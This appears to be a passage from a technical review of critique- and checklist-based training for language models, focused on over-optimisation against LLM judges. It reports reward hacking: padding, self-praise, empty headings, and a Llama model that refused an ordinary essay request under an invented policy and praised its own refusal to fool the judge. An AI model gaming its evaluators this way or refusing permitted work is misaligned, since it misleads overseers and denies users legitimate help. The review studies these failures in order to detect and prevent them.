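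Trained on 4,000 problems, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 47.1% over eight test sets, compared with 42.7% for the best comparable method without critiques and 44.6% for a version that used only verdicts. When Zhang and colleagues added the parts of the method one at a time, language feedback added 0.6 points, choosing better revisions added 0.7, and the weighting added 3.1. Much of the benefit therefore depends on how the training uses the revisions, though the critiques' contribution may exceed 0.6 points because the weighting needs revisions to act on.

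The average also makes the gain look broader than it was. More than four-fifths of the 4.4 points came from two small competition sets, where the model solved 9 more of the 40 problems in one and 2 more of the 30 in the other. On the other six sets, the average gain was about one point.

*Critique-Coder* (2025) combines ordinary reinforcement learning on writing programs with rewards for correctly judging whether programs are right. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 59.0% on LiveCodeBench, 2.4 points more than with ordinary reinforcement learning alone. Training only on critiques did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning because the model got no practice at writing programs.

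*ExecuCritic* (2026) trains a programmer and a critic together, as two small sets of parameters added to one shared model. The critic is trained on the programmer's latest programs, so it learns to recognise the mistakes the programmer currently makes. This addresses the same mismatch that Kumar and colleagues found when they trained a model on another version's mistakes.

### Checklists as rewards

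For open-ended answers, a judge's checklist score can serve as the reward. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried this on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific questions. A model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each question, based on a reference answer. Qwen2.5-7B then wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o mini scored them.

One study compared two ways for a judge to score answers against a checklist. In the first, the judge checked each criterion separately and a formula added up the weights. In the second, the judge read the whole checklist and gave a single rating from 1 to 10. The single rating worked better overall, and it beat a judge that rated answers without a checklist by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, both in relative terms. A fixed list of general criteria did worse than a separate checklist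 for each question, because it missed what each question required.

A smaller experiment separates the effect of the checklist from that of the reference answer. Gunjal and colleagues trained on 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Rating without checklist or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
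| Model's checklist, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model's checklist, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written checklist | 34.8% |

A reference answer alone added 7.8 points to the plain rating, a checklist alone added 8.1, and the two together added 12.0. The checklist therefore contributes something beyond the content of the reference answer. However, GPT-4o mini both gave the training rewards and graded HealthBench, so part of the gain may come from over-optimisation. The improvement on GPQA is smaller but more convincing, because its questions have fixed answers.

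*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) covers everyday requests. Qwen2.5-72B wrote checklists for 130,000 requests after seeing answers of varying quality, which helped it identify ways an answer could fail. It then scored two answers to each request on every criterion, averaging 25 ratings to reduce random variation. A program also checked criteria such as required keywords.

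The training used *direct preference optimisation*, which makes the better answer in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely. Only the 40% of pairs that differed most on some criterion were used, since near-ties provide little information about quality. An early version sometimes produced an overview of an answer instead of the answer, so a criterion requiring a direct response was added to every checklist.

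In "Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models", training with checklists raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on InFoBench, a test of following detailed requests, from 78.1% to 84.1%. Training with the same judge but no checklist lowered it to 76.1%. Two reward models came close to the checklists, at 82.0% and 83.5%, but both lowered the average on IFEval, a test of simple instructions that a program can check, while the checklists raised it from 77.3% to 78.6%. One reward model did much better than the checklists on a test of general conversation, so the title is too sweeping. Unlike either reward model, though, the checklists improved results on all five benchmarks.

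Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which combining right-or-wrong rewards for problems with fixed answers with checklist rewards for open-ended questions worked better than using either kind alone.

### Training on the model's own verdicts

All these methods depend on outside information, such as tests, reference answers or a stronger judge. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model could improve without any. They used puzzles in which each person is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. The model must work out who is which, and each puzzle has exactly one solution. They trained Gemma 3 models of three sizes on puzzles with two or three people and tested them on puzzles with two to eight.

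In the first method, the model wrote eight answers to each puzzle and judged each one 16 times. It then learned to prefer answers it had mostly accepted over those it had mostly rejected. The second method, RevisionSE, also used the model's critiques. The model revised a rejected answer for up to four rounds, and whenever it accepted a revision, it learned to prefer that revision to the version it had just rejected. A third version used the true solutions to label the answers. The table gives test accuracy. The first method has a range because Qi and colleagues tried four thresholds for accepting or rejecting an answer.

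| Model | Before training | Own verdicts | RevisionSE | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8% | 5.6–8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0% | 38.4–40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 47.5–51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |

The smallest model's own verdicts lowered its accuracy at three of the four thresholds, and RevisionSE left its accuracy unchanged. In a sample, the model accepted 16 of 50 right answers and 15 of 50 wrong ones, so its verdicts were almost useless as labels. Its revisions also made right answers wrong nearly as often as they corrected wrong ones.

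With RevisionSE, the largest model scored within a point of the same model trained on true labels. This result may not extend to other models, since Qwen2.5-7B rose only from 17.3% to 19.4% with RevisionSE, compared with 30.6% with true labels.

The models also seem to have become more consistent without learning to solve many new puzzles. Three rounds of training on its own verdicts raised the share of puzzles Gemma 3 4B solved on a single attempt from 31.0% to 44.1%, but the share it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose only from 78.0% to 78.8%. On more varied mathematics problems, where the model had to judge free-form solutions, one round added only 1.6 points on one standard test and slightly lowered the score on another.

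Before training a model on its own verdicts, a team should test those verdicts as it would any other judge's. Even a modest number of true labels may be more valuable than further rounds of such training. After Gemma 3 4B had trained on its own verdicts for two rounds, a third such round added at most 0.8 points, but a third round with true labels raised its score from 43.3% to 52.6%.

### Critics that help people

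Some researchers have trained critics to help human readers rather than to help a model revise its answers. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on critiques written by people. Reviewers found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read the model's critiques. The results also suggested that models can sometimes detect a flaw but fail to describe it.

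*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, an OpenAI model trained to review code. People inserted bugs into programs and described them, so the researchers had known bugs to look for. Other people rated critiques, and the researchers used these ratings as the reward in training. On naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

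Longer, more thorough critiques identified more real bugs but also contained more false reports. CriticGPT's developers could adjust this balance when the model wrote a critique. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. The best setting depends on whether a person or an automatic reviser will use the critique, because a careful person can dismiss a false complaint that an automatic reviser might act on.

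Critiques of stories cannot be checked against tests or inserted bugs. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth, 2026) instead trained critics with rewards from three small models trained on human ratings of 1,920 earlier critiques. The models predicted whether a critique identified the story's biggest problem, was specific to that story, and would improve the story if the writer followed it. The trained critics did better than Gemini 2.5 Flash in automatic and human evaluations, and practical suggestions contributed most to the improvement.

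CTRL rewards its critic based on the revised program, while Stahl and colleagues reward the critique itself. Their method doesn't need a reviser, but the critic might learn to write critiques that sound helpful but aren't. Their predicted ratings matched human ratings well for specificity (a correlation of 0.87) but less well for finding the biggest problem (0.54). DeepSeekMath-V2 guards against a related failure by training a second model to check whether the faults reported in a critique are real.

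### From tasks with a verifier to tasks without one

A critic trained on code would be much more useful if it also helped with medical advice or essays, where reliable rewards are scarce. Most of the evidence that critics transfer comes from other tasks with right answers. CTRL, a critic trained only on programming, chose the better of two answers 64.3% of the time on JudgeBench, which also covers knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Much stronger models had comparable scores, but CTRL's advantage was on coding questions. The test also measured only CTRL's choices and not its critiques, which are often poor even when a model judges well.

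*Critique-Coder* was trained only on code, but it beat ordinary reinforcement learning by 4.0 points on four logic tasks, a larger gain than on programming. This shows that practice at judging programs can improve a model's own reasoning, which is a different skill from helping another model revise. Critique-GRPO, trained on mathematics, beat the best method without critiques by 0.9 and 2.5 points on two tests of science and general knowledge, and lost by 1.0 point on a third.

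The closest evidence for open-ended tasks comes from CriticGPT. It found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated as flawless, and most of those tasks did not involve code. This suggests that some skill at finding faults carries over to tasks other than code. But a factual error is easier to confirm than a weak argument in an essay, and the experiment did not measure whether the critiques led to better revisions.

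There is also evidence that transfer can fail between closely related tasks. Mahdavi and colleagues trained a verifier on expert-marked proofs, but it hardly improved on problems with numerical answers, probably because it had learned to recognize incomplete proofs. A critic trained on code could similarly learn habits that suit code, such as checking for unhandled special cases, and then criticize an essay for leaving out qualifications it doesn't need.

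The case that trained critics transfer to other tasks is therefore moderate for tasks with right answers and weak for open-ended writing. A critic trained on code is worth trying on other tasks, but its record on code doesn't justify trusting it there. The useful test is to revise the same drafts using feedback from the trained critic and from the same model before critic training, then have people compare the revisions blind.

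## Telling real improvement from answers that only satisfy the judge

A judge's error rates on a fixed set of answers do not show how it will perform when its scores guide revision or training. Both processes favor answers that score highly, and an answer can score highly because it is good or because the judge overrates it.

Suppose a model writes four drafts whose true quality is 72, 68, 64 and 60 points. The judge scores them 66, 69, 72 and 57, so its errors are −6, +1, +8 and −3. These errors average zero, but the judge picks the third draft because it overrates it by 8 points. That draft's true quality is 64, below the four drafts' average of 66.

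The chosen draft is usually better than average. The table gives the expected results when true quality averages 60 points with a standard deviation of 10 (about two-thirds of drafts fall between 50 and 70) and the judge's errors are independent with the same standard deviation. In the last column, one draft in 1,000 has a true quality of only 20 points, but the judge scores it above all the others.

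| Drafts (N) | Judge's score for the chosen draft | Its true quality | True quality if 1 draft in 1,000 fools the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 4 | 75 | 67 | 67 |
| 16 | 85 | 72 | 72 |
| 64 | 93 | 77 | 73 |
| 256 | 100 | 80 | 66 |

When the judge makes only ordinary errors, choosing from more drafts keeps helping, but only half of the apparent gain is real, because half of the variation in scores comes from the judge's mistakes. The rare bad drafts that the judge overrates hardly matter when there are four drafts to choose from. With 256, there is a 23% chance that one appears and is chosen, and true quality falls while the judge's score keeps rising.

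Reinforcement learning compares several attempts at each of thousands of questions, so a trick that succeeds by accident on one question can spread to the answers to all of them. A revision loop that keeps the higher-scoring version makes the same kind of comparison one round at a time, and each critique also steers the next version towards what the judge rewards.

### The over-optimisation curves

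Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect and plotted it as curves in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which the researchers used to train smaller reward models. They then optimised answers against a small model's score and checked the results with the large one.

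They measured the amount of optimisation by KL divergence, which describes how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. For the best of N answers, it is ln N − (N − 1)/N. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain according to the large model closely followed

d(α − βd) for best-of-N, and d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning

Here α describes the early gains and β describes how quickly over-optimisation reduces them. Both depend on the small reward model. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from results with N up to 1,000 and then tested it successfully with N up to 60,000.

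Larger reward models and more training comparisons gave better results. A larger answering model gained less from optimisation but did not over-optimise more. Gao and colleagues also proved that normally distributed errors, like those in the third column of the table, make the real gain smaller than the apparent one. Such errors can't make quality fall, so the declines they observed need another explanation, such as unusual answers on which the reward model is badly wrong.

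In a recent repetition, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter model as the reference to study how far it is safe to optimise. The attainable gain grew roughly with the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of training comparisons, whichever was smaller. Once the divergence reaches that logarithm, more divergence risks over-optimisation. By this formula, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the attainable gain by only about 25%.

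The same rise and fall appears when a judge scores answers against checklists. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with GPT-4o mini as the judge, and used the more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a held-out grader. Every 20 training steps, both scored the model's answers to HealthBench-Hard questions. The held-out score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o mini's score kept rising to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points. On scientific questions, the held-out score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600.

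### Revision without any training

Over-optimisation can happen without any change to a model's parameters. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 revise 23 personal essays from college applications. The same model acted as both author and judge, and each essay went through five rounds. Three people with a background in the humanities scored every version using the judge's criteria, and none of them saw two versions of the same essay from one run.

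With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose and then levelled off, while the human scores fell at the end. Both sets of scores showed continued improvement only in grammar and punctuation. On depth, detail and style, the human scores stopped rising after one round or fell in the last few. With GPT-4 the judge's scores were also too high, but the human scores rose in the later rounds.

A second copy of GPT-3.5, which scored each essay without seeing the earlier rounds, gave scores close to the human ones. The inflation was clear only when author and judge could see the same number of earlier rounds. The study used 23 essays, so the lack of a significant gap in the other conditions is weak evidence that none existed. Still, giving the judge a fresh context takes no extra effort, and Rethlas does this with its referee for mathematical proofs.

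*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested six models on translation, writing from a list of required concepts, and mathematics, with up to ten rounds of revision. A model kept a revision only if it scored the revision higher than the answer it would replace, which is the selection rule in the table above. On all three tasks, the gap between the models' scores for their own answers and the lower measured quality grew over the rounds. In one translation, GPT-4 scored its first three versions −11, −10 and 0, where 0 means perfect. A human scored them −11, −12 and −11. All three versions wrongly described four rats, when the original was about four-month-old mice, and the revisions mainly changed words such as "said" to "clarified".

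Xu and colleagues measured translation quality automatically for their main results, but one graduate student also checked 50 translations per model from before the first round and after the tenth. On a 25-point scale, GPT-4's average overestimate of its own work rose from 8.1 points to 14.6, and Gemini's rose from 9.6 to 17.6. Larger models and accurate outside feedback reduced this overestimation.

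These experiments used older models, so their effect sizes should not be applied to current ones, but the mechanism still operates. In 2026, critiques from the judge in SAGE, the system for formalising mathematics, raised that judge's pass rate far more than a held-out grader's. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* reports that agents built on three frontier models can improve a proxy measure of their code without improving its performance on the real tasks.

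### How a checklist can reward worse answers

A falling held-out score can mean that the judge misapplies the checklist or that the checklist is incomplete. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these causes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions with either GPT-4o mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then applied the same checklists to the same answers.

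At each checkpoint, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to pass and measured the share that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, this share grew from 39% to 65% on medical questions during training. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. GPT-4o mini, the weaker judge, made about seven times as many false acceptances, but both judges made the same kinds, such as passing a criterion with two requirements when the answer met only one, or crediting a point that the answer never stated.

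The second test removed the checklists. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the three-model panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used checklists. Without them, it preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

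The checklists help explain this, because about 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and less than 9% depended on the answer being correct or leaving something out. During training, the answers became much longer and made more false claims. Recent judges tend to give padded answers lower scores, so the preference for the untrained model may be somewhat exaggerated, but that would not explain the additional false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each version only once and did not test whether rebalancing the checklists would fix the problem.

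In real training it is hard to tell which of a judge's many biases a model has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore introduced known biases. They added a bonus to an ordinary judge's score whenever an answer had an irrelevant feature, such as particular words, a particular format or self-praise. Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between step 68 and step 478. It generally did so sooner when the feature already tended to occur in good answers. In the other two settings, the feature was probably too rare for the model to discover in the time available.

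Exploiting the bonus damaged the skill that the training was meant to improve. On HealthBench, the model trained with a bonus for self-praise scored 36.1, while one trained with no bonus scored 47.4. A general benchmark might not show this damage. Among models trained to follow instructions, the self-praising one did much worse on an instruction-following test (23.7 against 33.3) but slightly better on Arena-Hard, where another language model compares the answers.

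### When the stronger judge is fooled too

Several of the training experiments above rely on a stronger model to detect what the training judge misses. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) show in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that this check can fail. Their reference judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and they used these scores to train smaller Qwen3 judges. Some of the small judges gave a score immediately, while others first learned to reproduce the reference judge's reasoning. Each small judge then supplied the reward for training three answering models for up to 1,200 steps, and the reference judge scored the trained models' answers to 1,000 new requests.

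Every model trained with an immediate-scoring judge eventually over-optimised. Its score from that judge came close to the maximum while its score from the reference judge collapsed. Larger judges only delayed the collapse. Giving a judge checklists written by the reference judge improved its accuracy but did not prevent the collapse.

The reasoning judges did not solve the problem, even though both scores kept rising. When asked for an essay on the habits of successful people, the trained Llama-3.1-8B refused, invented a policy that prohibited such essays, and added an assessment praising its own refusal. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 answers, and the model used this strategy in all of them. The reference judge accepted it even after they rewrote the judge's instructions to guard against it.

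The reference judge was not fully independent, because the small judges had learned from its reasoning and could have inherited its weaknesses. But the strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. In Arena-Hard's creative writing test, GPT-4.1 rated the Llama model's answers better than the baseline's about 90% of the time, which placed the Llama model above Gemini 2.5. The other two answering models did not do as well on that test, so not every model will learn such a strategy. A person reading a handful of the answers would have seen the failure at once.

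### Warning signs

The most useful sign that revisions only satisfy the judge is a widening gap between its scores and those of a held-out grader. A constant gap may only mean that one of them is stricter. Yang and colleagues point out that a fixed bias cannot make one score fall while the other rises, although this could happen if the held-out grader's errors change as the answers change. In a revision loop, the held-out grader only needs to score the first and last versions of a sample of answers, so that its gain can be compared with the judge's.

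The answers often change visibly. In the runs by Yang and colleagues, late answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every late answer to a scientific question reached the length limit. Growing length alone is weak evidence, because a better answer may need more words. It is more worrying when the held-out score has stopped rising, or when the new text repeats from one question to the next. A simple program can count stock phrases and remarks about how well the answer meets the request.

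A sudden improvement in the judge's score, or a score close to the maximum, is also a reason to read some answers. The Llama model's score from the reference judge rose slowly for at least 700 steps and then jumped, probably when the model learned its strategy.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a sign of real improvement that requires access to the trained model's probabilities but no second judge. They put the checklist in the model's prompt, collected its answers, and measured how much less likely the model was to write the same answers without the checklist. Successful training shrinks this difference. With the weaker judge, the difference stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the panel's score peaking, while the training judge's score did not indicate that training should stop.

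### Which remedies help

A held-out grader should come from a different model family from the judge and should sometimes compare answers without the checklist. If a team tries 20 versions of a loop and keeps the one with the highest held-out score, the grader is no longer held out, because the team has selected for the grader's errors. The final comparison then needs new questions and preferably another grader.

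People should read a sample even when every model gives the same verdict. In a blind comparison of 100 pairs of first and final answers, a 60 to 40 split is about the smallest that stands out from chance. With 400 pairs, a 55 to 45 split is enough. Twenty answers are too few to measure a small improvement, but reading them can reveal an invented policy or a page of empty headings.

Stopping earlier is easy and effective if a held-out grader shows where to stop. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, penalising the model for moving away from its original answers had about the same effect as early stopping, but a similar penalty did not solve the problem in the models trained by Liu and colleagues. For revision without training, the equivalent is to allow fewer rounds and keep the earlier version when a held-out comparison shows no improvement.

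Programs should check whatever they can, because praise and confident wording cannot influence them. Models can still game these checks, as they do with tests.

A more accurate judge also helps. In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, training with the stronger judge cut the loss of overall quality by more than half in both subjects. It did not remove the loss, because even a perfect judge would give high scores to answers that satisfy an incomplete checklist. Adding criteria for false claims, irrelevant material and unnecessary length addresses the checklist's gaps more directly, though nobody can list every way an answer can go wrong.

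### Checklists that change during training

Yang and colleagues gave the model a less predictable target than a fixed checklist by leaving out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. They scored all attempts at the same question on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stayed comparable. Over steps 400 to 600, leaving out about half of the criteria raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average held-out score from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on scientific ones.

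These runs still declined after their peaks. The ordinary run reached 31.2% and 67.5% at its best, above both averages with random omissions, so stopping it at the right time would have helped more. Random omission is most useful when a team cannot do frequent held-out grading.

Other methods write new criteria as the answers change. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search for sources and write long research answers. Their procedure works as follows:

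1. Before training, a language model searches the web for each question and writes a first checklist from what it finds.
2. At each training step, the model in training writes several answers. The checklist writer compares them and adds criteria for strengths that the list does not yet cover and for faults it sees, including attempts to game the score.
3. A judge scores the answers on all the criteria.
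4. The system deletes added criteria on which every answer scored the same and keeps a limited number of those that separate the answers most.

For example, if the model starts copying passages word for word from its sources to make its citations look precise, the checklist writer can add a criterion against copying.

Replacing criteria during training can improve results, because a criterion no longer distinguishes better answers from worse ones once every attempt gets full credit on it. *RARE* (2026) tracked when each original criterion first reached this point across all eight attempts at a question, and found that more and more did so as training went on. The researchers then continued training from the same saved model with either the original or a revised checklist, and the revised one led to better results over the next 20 steps.

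The criteria that separate answers most may not be the best ones to keep. Yang and colleagues tested a method that gives such criteria more weight, and it did worse on the held-out grader than ordinary training. They suggest that the method may have put the most pressure on the criteria the model was learning to game. DR Tulu also adds new criteria, which may offset this problem, but the two results have not been reconciled.

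Changing the criteria also leaves much of the reward unchanged. *EvoRS* (2026) observes that these methods generally keep the same procedure for turning verdicts into a score. They usually keep the same judge too, and a model can learn that judge's preferences whatever criteria are listed. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), which trains the checklist writer alongside the answering model, warns of this risk and says that its own checks do not replace large-scale human validation.

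### Gains that independent graders confirm

Despite these failures, judge feedback can do more than teach models to please judges. Many of the experiments used weak judges or trained for a long time, sometimes to study the failure. In the medical run by Yang and colleagues, both scores rose for roughly the first 240 steps. Reinforcement learning raised DR Tulu's HealthBench score from 38.1 to 52.8 and its scores on each of four benchmarks by 6.4 to 16.0 points. A single judge-guided revision also raised the scores from a separate grader in every combination that Zhang and colleagues tested.

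Such a gain is weaker evidence of real improvement the more the grader has in common with the judge. Zhang and colleagues' grader applied the same checklists as the judge, so it would tend to miss whatever the checklists left out. DR Tulu's result is more convincing because people wrote or checked the benchmarks' criteria separately from its training, although models still applied those criteria.

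Even separate criteria may not be enough to show real improvement. The model that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with the stronger judge improved on HealthBench up to the last checkpoint, yet judges working without a checklist preferred the untrained model's answers on HealthBench questions too. Like the checklists used in training, HealthBench mostly rewards what an answer contains, so it can miss the same flaws.

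The best way to confirm an improvement is therefore to use a grader that shares neither the judge's model nor its standard. For questions with fixed answers, a program can check the responses against those answers. For the ibuprofen reply, a pharmacist could read the first and last versions in random order, without the checklist, and choose which one to give the patient.
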